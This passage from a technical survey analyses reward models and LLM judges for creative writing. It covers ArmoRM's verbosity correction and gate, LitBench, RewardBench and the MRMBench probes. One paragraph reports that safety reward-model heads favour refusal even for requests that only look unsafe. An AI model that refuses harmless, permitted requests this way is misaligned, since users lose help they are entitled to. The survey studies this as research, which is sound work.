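Length is a more serious problem. The paper describes the two texts in each pair as matched for length, but in English the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. This difference may favour any scorer that prefers longer texts, and the comparison doesn't include a baseline that always picks the longer text.

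Fein and colleagues removed the advantage of longer stories from LitBench. Each of its 2,480 test pairs contains two stories that Reddit users wrote for the same writing prompt, and users' upvotes decide the winner. The winning story needed a clear lead in upvotes despite being posted later and having less time to collect them. The researchers then dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Without training on such stories, the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes 73% of the time, and three small open models agreed 58% to 66% of the time. After training on 43,827 similar pairs, the best scalar model and the best generative model both reached 78%.

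### What explains the gap between model types

Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative writing takes explicit reasoning, which generative reward models do and scalar ones don't. Their results give this limited support. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B reasons before it chooses, but it scored 56.8% in English, lower than the scalar RM-Mistral-7B. Among the LLM judges, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.5%. Across the judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was close to zero.

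LitBench offers a fairer comparison because its scalar and generative models were trained on the same stories, and the gap between them disappears there. When Fein and colleagues trained the generative model to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, even though the sample reasoning came from a stronger model.

Training data therefore looks like a better explanation than model type. A reward model trained mostly on chat answers has learned from many pairs in which the better response is the correct or safe one, and few in which two competent stories differ in wit or surprise. *StoryAlign* (2026) supports this explanation. Existing reward models predicted people's preferences between stories poorly and often scored stories by language models above stories by people. A reward model trained on a large set of story preferences did best on the paper's benchmark.

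Another possible explanation is what the scorer reads. A scalar model scores each text alone, while a generative model can read both texts together and work from a list of criteria. *UniCreative* (2026) argues for generative models on the grounds that a grade such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something to compare it with, and that a generative model can write new criteria for each request. This may well help a model that has never seen preferences between stories. But the scalar models in LitBench scored each story alone and did as well as the generative ones, so reading both texts isn't essential once the training data fit the task. On the writing tasks in RMGAP, the best scalar model beat a general language model of similar size, by 67.7% to 62.4%.

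No study here varies the type of model, the training data and the reasoning separately across several kinds of writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares several ways of training generative reward models, but states that its results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also found that accuracy on pairs like those in the training data doesn't by itself predict how useful a reward model is for training a language model. Some half-trained reward models worked better than fully trained ones.

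Good accuracy on LitBench carried over only partly to new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used their trained scalar model to pick the best and worst for each prompt, and showed these to 46 people. The people preferred the scalar model's top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41% of the time. The scores contain some information about which stories people like, but a 16-point lead is small for a comparison between the highest- and lowest-scoring stories.

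### Newer judges and the order of the texts

Models used as judges in 2026 still often get these comparisons wrong. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, one of them both with and without step-by-step thinking, on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench. They averaged 57.7% with a plain instruction and 57.8% when a list of criteria was added. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% with the plain instruction and 57.2% with the criteria. OpenAI and other companies have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what the best judges can do now.

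Many verdicts depended on which text came first. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted its earlier verdict on 62.0% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46.0% and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6%. The researchers average accuracy over both orders, so a pair with contradictory verdicts counts as half right. If no judge declared a tie, this implies that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 58.4% accuracy overall, agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Kimi-K2.6, with 55.9% overall, agreed with them on only about 57% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same.

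Showing each pair in both orders exposes this problem but doubles the number of predictions. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models using human critiques, therefore makes 4,960 predictions for LitBench's 2,480 comparisons. A scalar reward model avoids the problem because it scores each text separately.

### What the creative-writing labels measure

A scorer that agreed with every label in these tests would be good at identifying which text readers think is better. It would be measuring quality, in the sense used so far, rather than the amount of creativity.

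The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench judged originality, structure, clarity and whether the text followed the request. The 51 categories include meeting minutes and product manuals, where originality matters little. A grade of 1 covers both texts that follow a rigid template and texts in the wrong language. The losing texts in the Chinese pairs average 1.1, so many of these pairs probably compare a decent text with a visibly flawed one. A scorer can rank such pairs correctly without recognising creativity.

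LitBench's labels reflect what Reddit users enjoyed. Fein and colleagues read 50 of its story pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, clever wordplay or surprising humour, while many of the losers felt dry or confusing. A twist is a fair sign of originality, but a familiar joke told well can also win upvotes. The researchers add that people upvote partly for social reasons that have little to do with the writing.

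Asking which story is "more creative" rather than "better" can also affect whether a judge gives usable answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) studies how language models judge very short stories. In a pilot, a check of the judges' competence worked when they were asked which story was "better" but failed when they were asked which was more "creative". The researchers switched the check to "better" before the main runs, so passing it shows that a judge can recognise a better story, but not necessarily a more creative one.

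## How ArmoRM scores attributes

ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) predicts 19 ratings for each response, subtracts a penalty for verbosity, and combines the results using weights that depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues designed it this way to help separate the effect of length from the rest of the reward, which a single score doesn't allow. They give the example of a response whose high score is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. If a reward model reported the two parts separately, people could see the problem and remove the part due to length.

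### From a frozen model to 19 ratings

ArmoRM is built on top of a scalar reward model. Wang and colleagues took a version of Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta, that four of them had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss in an earlier project with other researchers. They removed its output layer and froze the rest, called the backbone, so that further training left it unchanged. After processing a prompt x and a response y, the backbone produces a list of 4,096 numbers, f(x, y), that represents both. Each head i multiplies these numbers by its own weights w_i and adds up the results:

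r_i(x, y) = w_iᵀ f(x, y)

The team chose the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded ratings across the training examples. This is ordinary linear regression, which takes so little computation that they ran it on a CPU.

A head can only use information that a weighted sum can extract from the backbone's representation. The backbone was last trained to predict overall preferences, which doesn't require it to represent length separately from completeness or politeness. It probably still represents length fairly well, since it started out as a general language model, but fitting the heads can't add information the backbone lacks.

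Wang and colleagues used ratings instead of pairs because converting ratings to pairwise preferences loses information. A pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Training on ratings also means each head's output can be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, which is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

The datasets use different scales, such as 0 to 4 for HelpSteer and 1 to 10 for UltraFeedback, another of the datasets, so the team converted all ratings linearly to a range between 0 and 1. The documentation for the released model, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, includes the formula for converting the HelpSteer heads back:

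rating = 5 × head − 0.5

A verbosity score of 0.30 corresponds to a HelpSteer rating of 1 (pretty short), 0.50 to a rating of 2 (average length) and 0.70 to a rating of 3 (moderately long). The ends of the HelpSteer scale are at 0.1 and 0.9, so treating 0 and 1 as the ends leads to slight misreadings.

The documentation also includes a worked example in which the prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful" and the response is a bare list of nine words, with "Stunning" in it twice.

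| HelpSteer head | Human rating | ArmoRM's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 |

The largest error is for verbosity, where the annotator chose "average length" and the head's prediction is close to "pretty short". The response is only nine words long, so the head's prediction is arguably more sensible. One example can't establish how accurate the head is, but it illustrates the kind of rating the head is trained on. Linear regression is fitted to predict the average rating of responses with similar backbone representations, so when annotators are inconsistent, its predictions move towards the middle of the scale. The verbosity head may therefore show a smaller difference between two methods than a group of annotators would report.

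### The heads and their raters

The 19 heads come from eight datasets. Wang and colleagues identify the raters for only two of them, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. For two others, the rater information in the table comes from the datasets' titles, which describe BeaverTails as a human-preference dataset and CodeUltraFeedback as an LLM-as-a-judge dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Heads | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
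| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | about 200 people in the US |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability | LLM judges |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | is safe (true or false) | people |
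| Prometheus | 200,000 | score | not named |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality | not named |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge LM | not named |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own (adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following) | not named |

ArmoRM has two heads each for helpfulness, complexity and instruction following. Wang and colleagues considered merging similar heads but kept them separate because the ratings behind them came from different judges using different guidelines. "ArmoRM's helpfulness score" can therefore mean a predicted rating from people in the US or from GPT-4.

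Most examples have ratings from only one dataset. A HelpSteer response, for example, has ratings for only five of the 19 attributes, so the training loss leaves out the missing ones. Because the backbone is frozen and each head has its own weights, training amounts to fitting 19 separate regressions. The verbosity head therefore learns only from the 35,000 HelpSteer examples, about 6% of the roughly 585,000 total. Its scores may not be accurate on prompts unlike those in HelpSteer, such as requests for long stories.

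ArmoRM has a head for verbosity but none for conciseness or creativity. The nearest substitute for conciseness is a low verbosity score. No head is a close substitute for creativity, because the overall-quality heads would mix it with everything else that makes a response good, and the code-style head is based on ratings of programs.

### Subtracting verbosity

Wang and colleagues found that most heads correlate strongly with the verbosity head, so a plain mixture of the heads would favour wordy responses. They correct each head by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

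r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose

ArmoRM corrects the score from each head i with a penalty, λ_i, chosen so that the corrected score has a Spearman correlation of zero with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares how two scores rank the same responses. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if one score has no overall tendency to rise or fall as the other rises.

If they had used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ_i would have a simple formula. The corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity when

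Cov(r_i − λ_i · r_verbose, r_verbose) = Cov(r_i, r_verbose) − λ_i · Var(r_verbose) = 0,

so λ_i = Cov(r_i, r_verbose) / Var(r_verbose). This is the slope of a regression line, or how much head i typically rises when the verbosity score rises by one. Spearman correlation has no such formula, so finding λ_i takes a search, but the idea is the same.

Suppose a short answer scores 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.30 for verbosity, a long one scores 0.66 and 0.70, and λ is 0.2 (all invented numbers). Before the correction, the long answer is ahead. Afterwards, the short one is:

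short: 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54

long: 0.66 − 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.52

The two answers switch order for any λ above 0.15, which is the helpfulness gap (0.06) divided by the verbosity gap (0.40). With a λ of 0.2, an answer that is 0.40 more verbose is expected to be 0.08 more helpful, but this one is only 0.06 more helpful. The corrected score thus roughly measures how helpful an answer is compared with others of similar verbosity.

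This correction is a reasonable way to stop padding from raising the score. But longer answers may get higher helpfulness ratings partly because they cover more of the question, and the correction removes that advantage too. A long answer made up of necessary steps gets the same penalty as an equally verbose one that repeats itself.

Each head also uses a single λ for every kind of prompt. Detail may improve an answer about how to repair a bicycle but spoil an answer to a yes-or-no question. The correlation with verbosity can be zero across all of UltraFeedback even if the penalty is too large for the first kind of prompt and too small for the second. UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings, so the correction relies on predictions from the verbosity head, which was trained only on HelpSteer.

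### The gate

ArmoRM's gate is a small neural network with three hidden layers. Its input is the backbone's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and its output is a list of 19 weights, g(x), that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected heads:

R(x, y) = g(x)ᵀ r′(x, y)

The weights vary because different prompts call for different standards. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt might draw out a dangerous answer, but it hardly matters for a maths question. The gate's input includes the whole prompt, so a request such as "be concise" can also change the weights.

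To train the gate, Wang and colleagues kept the backbone and the heads frozen and used the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million response pairs from ten datasets. They also multiplied R by a factor that starts at 100 and changes during training. The heads' scores lie mostly between 0 and 1, so two responses might differ by only 0.05. The Bradley–Terry formula would convert that gap into a 51% chance that the higher-scoring response wins. Multiplying the scores by 100 widens the gap to 5 and raises the chance to more than 99%.

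The gate learns from overall choices, like any scalar reward model, and this brings back some of the problems that separate heads were supposed to solve. For example, final scores may not be comparable across prompts. If the gate gives more weight to a generally high-scoring head for one prompt, every response to that prompt will tend to get a higher R. The individual heads have less of this problem because the regression ties them to ratings.

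Gate weights are also harder to interpret than the heads' names suggest. For the question about synonyms for "beautiful", Wang and colleagues list the three heads that count most in the final score. The largest weight, 0.199, is on code complexity, although the question has nothing to do with programming. The next two are −0.109 on verbosity and 0.079 on UltraFeedback's instruction following.

A likely explanation is that all 19 heads are weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers, so every head scores every response, even where the attribute it is named for doesn't apply. Training pushes the gate towards whatever mixture of heads best predicts the preferred response. The code-complexity head may happen to track something useful about word lists, in which case its weight wouldn't show that anyone cares about code complexity. The weighted heads add up exactly to the final score, but this breakdown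 isn't a list of people's reasons for their choices.

### How the final score treats a request for length

The negative weight on verbosity in that example may seem odd, since the gate's weights can't be negative. It comes from the correction. Writing v for the verbosity head and collecting the terms that contain its score gives

weight on r_v = g_v(x) · (1 − λ_v) − Σ g_i(x) · λ_i,

where the sum runs over the other 18 heads. Everything in the sum is positive or zero as long as the penalties are, so the sum can only push the weight down. The first term could push it up, but the rule for choosing penalties seems to exclude this. The verbosity score correlates perfectly with itself, and the only way to remove that correlation is to set λ_v to 1, which cancels the head completely. In that case, the weight on verbosity is negative or zero for every prompt. The gate can make the penalty smaller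 by favouring heads with a small λ, but it can't turn the penalty into a bonus.

The example below adds an instruction-following head with a λ of 0.1 to the two answers from before. All the numbers are invented.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness, corrected (λ = 0.2) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Instruction following | 0.58 | 0.66 |
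| Instruction following, corrected (λ = 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Final score with gate weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| Final score with gate weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.548 | 0.576 |

When most of the weight is on helpfulness, the total weight on verbosity is −0.18 and the short answer scores higher. Moving most of the weight to instruction following shrinks the total weight on verbosity to −0.12, and the long answer then scores higher.

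A request for length can also shift the final score toward longer answers through the heads themselves, because their scores depend on the prompt. Suppose the user adds "explain in as much detail as possible", and the instruction-following scores change to 0.40 for the short answer and 0.75 for the long one. Even with the first set of gate weights, the long answer now scores higher, at 0.552 to 0.506, though the correction reduces its lead from 0.118 to 0.046. If the request had changed the instruction-following scores too little, the short answer would still have scored higher.

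A verbosity head that matched the HelpSteer guidelines perfectly wouldn't remove this handicap. A request for detail should lower both answers' verbosity ratings, but if both fall by the same amount, the difference in their penalties stays the same.

When the request is to be concise, the same penalty favours the short answer. A study that uses ArmoRM's final score to measure how well a method follows both "be concise" and "be detailed" is therefore stricter about the second. If a method scores higher on "be concise", this may be partly because the final score tends to favour short answers, whether or not the request asks for them.

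The released model stores the correction as a 19 × 19 matrix that anyone can inspect. The verbosity row contains the negated penalties, and its fifth entry is 1 − λ_v. If that entry is 0, no gate weights can make the final score reward verbosity directly. The documentation's synonym example fits this account, but a negative weight for one prompt doesn't prove that the weight is negative for all prompts.

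At the example's weight of −0.109, an answer two HelpSteer levels more verbose than another loses about 0.043 points. In the study by Reber and colleagues, the longer version of the video-game answer scored 0.038 higher than the original, so a penalty of this size can decide which of two ordinary answers ranks higher. The penalty doesn't make ArmoRM favour short answers in general, since the longer rewrite scored higher in most of the examples printed in that study.

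To test how verbosity affects the released ArmoRM model, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) estimates a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to verbosity, moves the state along it, and records how the reward changes. ArmoRM's reward fell by 0.0032 per step, while the reward of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model, rose by 0.911. Because the two models use very different scales, the changes are easier to compare as shares of the average reward gap between paired responses in the verbosity test set, which are about 6% for ArmoRM and 18% for the Skywork model. In a separate test with three pairs of responses, length had almost no effect on ArmoRM's reward.

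These results suggest that verbosity has a weak influence, but they don't test the correction. Nadaf uses the plain average of the 19 heads as ArmoRM's reward direction, which leaves out both the penalties and the gate. This uncorrected average doesn't rise with verbosity, which is a little surprising because Wang and colleagues found that the heads correlate strongly with it. The reason may be that long responses in ordinary data are also more complete, whereas moving the internal state along a verbosity direction adds no content.

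### Other ways to combine attribute scores

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has only five heads, one for each HelpSteer2 attribute. The same human annotators gave all five ratings for a response, so no labels are missing and human ratings aren't mixed with GPT-4's. Because several annotators rated each response, the verbosity ratings should be less noisy than those used to train ArmoRM's verbosity head. But the model has more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM.

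Nemotron's five scores can be combined with fixed weights, which are easier to interpret than a gate. A verbosity weight of −0.3, for example, applies to every prompt. But fixed weights also stay the same when a user states a preference, such as asking for more detail, so only the five scores can change.

ENCORE, a method for combining the heads of safety reward models, gives less weight to heads whose ratings have high entropy, a measure of how evenly the ratings are spread over the possible values. With ratings from 0 to 4, a head that gives every value equally often has an entropy of log 5, or about 1.61. A head that gives one value 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other four has an entropy of about 0.46. ENCORE gives high-entropy heads less weight because they were found to be worse at identifying the safer response. It needs no further training.

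Widely spread ratings may well indicate that a safety rule is unclear, but for verbosity they may only mean that some responses are long and others short. Weighting style attributes by entropy could therefore reduce the weight of the attribute that varies most between responses, even when the user has asked about that attribute.

### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench, which came before RewardBench 2, tests reward models on pairs of responses. Its overall score is a weighted average of accuracy on four categories and a group of older test sets, with the older group counting half as much as each category. Wang and colleagues compared ArmoRM with the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. They also trained a version of ArmoRM that kept the 19 heads and the verbosity correction but used fixed weights instead of a gate.

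| Category | Bradley–Terry, same backbone | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gate | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| Older sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 67.4 |

ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model. The heads and the correction with fixed weights added 1.3 points, and replacing the fixed weights with the gate added the other 4.1. Most of the gate's improvement was in Chat Hard and Reasoning, and it lowered the Chat score by 2.5 points.

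It isn't clear how much of the total gain comes from splitting the reward into attributes. The gate learned from about a million pairs, and the comparison doesn't include a scalar model trained further on those same pairs, which might also have improved. The benefit of weights that depend on the prompt is better supported, because the fixed-weight version used the same training setup as the gate.

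None of these figures measures how accurate an individual head is. RewardBench tests whether the final score is higher for the better response, and a reward model could do well on that with a poor verbosity head. ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 89.0 therefore isn't a good reason to trust its verbosity scores.

ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench at its release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), although Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was already slightly ahead when Wang and colleagues published their paper in June 2024. By September 2025, ArmoRM had dropped to 24th on the leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). A later model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 95.0.

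Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 models on RewardBench 2, and ArmoRM is not among the 21 top models they list. The last model on the list averages 72.5. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 aren't directly comparable, because leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2.

The list does include URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a later model with a similar design. It is built on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model also on the list, and adds heads for the five HelpSteer2 attributes and a gate inspired by ArmoRM's. URM averages 73.9 and the scalar model 73.1. On precise instruction following, they score 45.0 and 42.5, a difference of four prompts out of 160. The heads and the gate seem to have added little here, though other differences in training could hide a larger effect.

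*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) includes a test closer to stated preferences, based on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. ArmoRM scored 0.573, which can be read as the chance that it scores a response that follows the instructions higher than one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The Skywork scalar model reached 0.586, so neither was good at telling whether a response did what the user had explicitly asked for. Across five benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming, ArmoRM averaged 0.599 and the Skywork model 0.602.

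## Whether an attribute score measures what its name says

ArmoRM's verbosity head is named after the ratings its developers fitted it to, which doesn't guarantee that it measures verbosity. Its scores may also vary with a response's overall quality, or with anything else that tended to go with high verbosity ratings in the training data. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, where questions meant to measure anxiety may partly measure depression. The methods they use to check for it also work for reward models.

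### Agreement and separation

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a measure should agree with other measures of the same attribute (convergent validity) and should not correlate with measures of different attributes (discriminant validity). To check both, they suggested measuring several attributes in several ways and putting all the correlations in one table. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses such a table to compare a new questionnaire for language models with an established personality test. The questionnaire passes if traits with a theoretical link, such as boldness and openness, correlate and unrelated traits don't.

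For a reward model, the attributes could be verbosity and helpfulness, and the two ways of measuring them could be the model's heads and human ratings. In this invented example, both heads pass:

| | People's verbosity ratings | People's helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity head | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.05 | 0.75 |

In this one, the verbosity head fails:

| | People's verbosity ratings | People's helpfulness ratings |
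|---|---|---|
| Verbosity head | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The failing head follows helpfulness more closely than verbosity, although its correlation of 0.45 with people's verbosity ratings might look acceptable on its own. If a new method raises the head's average score, the responses may be longer, or they may be more helpful without being longer.

An attribute score can agree with people's ratings only up to a limit, because no score can predict the noise in those ratings. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed on verbosity with a κ of about 0.55. If we treat that as the correlation between two annotators, even a perfect measure of verbosity would correlate with one annotator's ratings at only about √0.55 ≈ 0.74.

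A scorer can also agree with a dataset's labels by measuring the wrong attribute. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used surface features alone to predict the labels of five public datasets. Their predictor matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. In RewardBench, the shorter response is the correct one in 59.7% of pairs, so a scorer that always picked the shorter response would agree with the labels more often than chance.

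### How separate human ratings are

A head can't be expected to separate two attributes better than the ratings it learned from. Wang and colleagues report how strongly each rating correlates with helpfulness in both HelpSteer and HelpSteer2.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
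| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |

In HelpSteer, correctness is hardly distinguishable from helpfulness, though verbosity is clearly separate. Correctness has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness. Adding the other three attributes in a linear regression raises this only to 73.0%.

In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings (0.94) is higher than the agreement between two annotators on correctness (a κ of 0.79). Averaging three annotators' ratings makes them more reliable, but the average's reliability, estimated with a standard formula, is about 0.92, still no higher than the correlation. Part of the overlap comes from the definitions, since correctness includes completeness and an incomplete answer is usually less helpful. The same annotators also gave both ratings, so one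 person's misjudgment of a response could affect both.

Length may still matter to users despite the low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness. If responses with verbosity ratings of 0, 2 and 4 have helpfulness ratings of 2, 4 and 2, the correlation is zero, although length makes a large difference. A relationship like this could also help explain why the correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues take the fall as a sign that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less, but the responses had also grown from an average of 497 characters to 1,493. More detail tends to improve a very short answer but may do little for one that is already of ordinary length.

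In the Open Assistant ratings, creativity correlates moderately with quality (0.34), while humor has a weak negative correlation with it (−0.10). Some overlap between creativity and quality is expected if a creative response has to be valuable as well as original.

A reward model's heads, which each score one attribute, can correlate with each other more strongly than human ratings of those attributes do. ArmoRM's developers found that most of its heads correlate strongly with the verbosity head, whereas people's ratings of verbosity and helpfulness are only weakly related. The comparison isn't exact, because the two results come from different sets of responses.

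Safety reward models also provide indirect evidence of overlap. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with ten heads, each for a different safety rule, such as preventing discrimination. They then picked single heads at random and used each as the whole reward. On average, these heads scored the better response higher in 99.3% of pairs where the request was offensive and the right response was to refuse, but in 53.6% of pairs where the request only looked unsafe and the right response was to answer. This suggests that heads with different names share a general preference for refusals.

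### Confusion or real overlap

A high correlation between two scores can have two causes. Suppose a response has amounts a and b of two attributes, and the scorer adds the same overall impression h to both scores. The scores are then a + h and b + h, and their covariance is

Cov(a + h, b + h) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, h) + Cov(b, h) + Var(h).

The first term reflects attributes that actually occur together, as when a capable language model writes answers that are both more correct and clearer. The other terms come from the scorer. If a and b are unrelated and h is independent of both, with all three equally variable, the two scores correlate at 0.5. They also correlate at 0.5 if h is always zero and the attributes themselves correlate at 0.5, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the correlation alone.

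A scorer's opinion of one attribute can affect its score for another. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that goes back to Edward Thorndike in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for it. A language model rates one attribute of an asset, first on its own and then after reading praise or criticism of an unrelated attribute. Any shift towards the praise or criticism must come from the rater, since the attribute it is rating hasn't changed.

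LLM judges often give nearly the same score on every criterion. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark for chatbots, and found correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. When correlations are that high, separate scores for each criterion add little information beyond a single score. But some of the overlap may be real, because a stronger chatbot is likely to do better on several criteria.

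Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two causes. Twelve LLM judges each graded 977 Portuguese school essays on five criteria, and each judge's scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli then predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, and looked at the errors. If a judge scores both an essay's grammar and its argument higher than predicted, this suggests a halo. The errors on different criteria correlated at 0.26 on average, much lower than the raw scores did, so a large part of the overlap was probably real.

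Human raters show the same effect. Sunkavalli compared LLM judges with two trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the median correlation between errors was 0.19 for the judges and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On the second, it was 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the raters. These figures depend heavily on the fitted model. When Sunkavalli analysed the human raters without the judges, the raters' correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.26, so Sunkavalli treats the comparison with people as unresolved.

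The evidence is clearer for the practical remedy, which is to score each criterion in a separate call. When Sunkavalli did this with six of the cheaper judges, the median correlation between errors fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results for the same reason. The heads of a reward model can't be separated this way, because they all read the same internal state.

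### What MRMBench measures

Huo and colleagues' MRMBench benchmark (November 2025) tests whether a reward model's internal state contains any information about an attribute. It covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. For each attribute, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a small linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label people gave a response from the model's internal state at the end of that response. They then measure the probe's accuracy on about 1,000 other responses. The easy version has two classes per attribute, such as succinct and verbose, and the hard version adds a class in between.

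| Reward model | Verbosity, easy (%) | Verbosity, hard (%) | Complexity, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 79.3 | 62.9 | 90.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1 | 79.5 | 62.9 | 90.8 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.2 | 70.1 | 90.9 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 82.2 | 62.1 | 90.9 |

ArmoRM and FsfairX score almost the same, and on the hard version their scores are identical for all six attributes. FsfairX is almost certainly the scalar model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone. It matches the description of that model, a Llama-3 8B model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and a shared backbone would explain the matching scores. MRMBench trains its own probes on the backbone's internal state, so it doesn't test ArmoRM's heads or gate. The 79.3% is therefore not evidence of how accurate ArmoRM's verbosity head is.

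If the two backbones are the same, the small differences must come from training the probes. The largest is 1.5 points, for helpfulness on the easy version, so gaps of about that size between other models may mean little too.

Another problem is that a probe can score well by always giving the same answer. Of the 35 models with published scores, seven score exactly 82.2% for verbosity on the easy version, and none scores higher. Eleven score exactly 90.9% for complexity. Different models are unlikely to make the same number of errors unless their probes give the same answer every time. In the training data, 75% of responses count as succinct and 87% as basic. The paper doesn't give these shares for the test data, but always answering "succinct" would probably score 82.2%, and always answering "basic" would probably score 90.9%.

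RM-Gemma-2B's other results support this explanation. It scores 71.7% for helpfulness on both versions. A probe that always predicted "helpful" would also get the same accuracy on both, because the "helpful" class is the same in each. Across the six easy tasks, RM-Gemma-2B averages 74.4%, only 2.2 points less than ArmoRM.

ArmoRM's 79.3% for verbosity is thus probably lower than constant guessing would achieve. This doesn't prove that its internal state lacks the information, because accuracy hides how the errors are distributed. Suppose 82.2% of the test responses are succinct. A probe that is right about 80% of the succinct responses and 76% of the verbose ones has an overall accuracy of

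0.822 × 0.80 + 0.178 × 0.76 ≈ 79.3%.

A probe that is right about 95% of the succinct responses and only 7% of the verbose ones also gets 79.3%. The first probe is useful, but the second rarely recognises a verbose response. Averaging each probe's accuracy on the two classes would distinguish them, giving 78% for the first and 51% for the second. Always guessing the same class would give 50%.

The hard version is more informative. Three models score exactly 62.1% for verbosity, which may again come from constant guessing, and ArmoRM is less than a point above that. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B has the highest score, 70.1%, although on the easy version it looks no better than a constant guess. Its developers used HelpSteer2's verbosity ratings in training, which may be why its internal state represents length better.

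Huo and colleagues argue that MRMBench scores matter in practice. They trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, used each to train a language model, and had an LLM judge compare each trained model with the original. For every attribute, MRMBench accuracy correlated with the judged improvement at more than 0.8. However, reward models trained on more data may be better at everything, which would produce high correlations for all six attributes. If the scores measure separate attributes, verbosity accuracy should predict changes in verbosity better than it predicts changes in, say, coherence.

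### An attribute the model encodes but doesn't use

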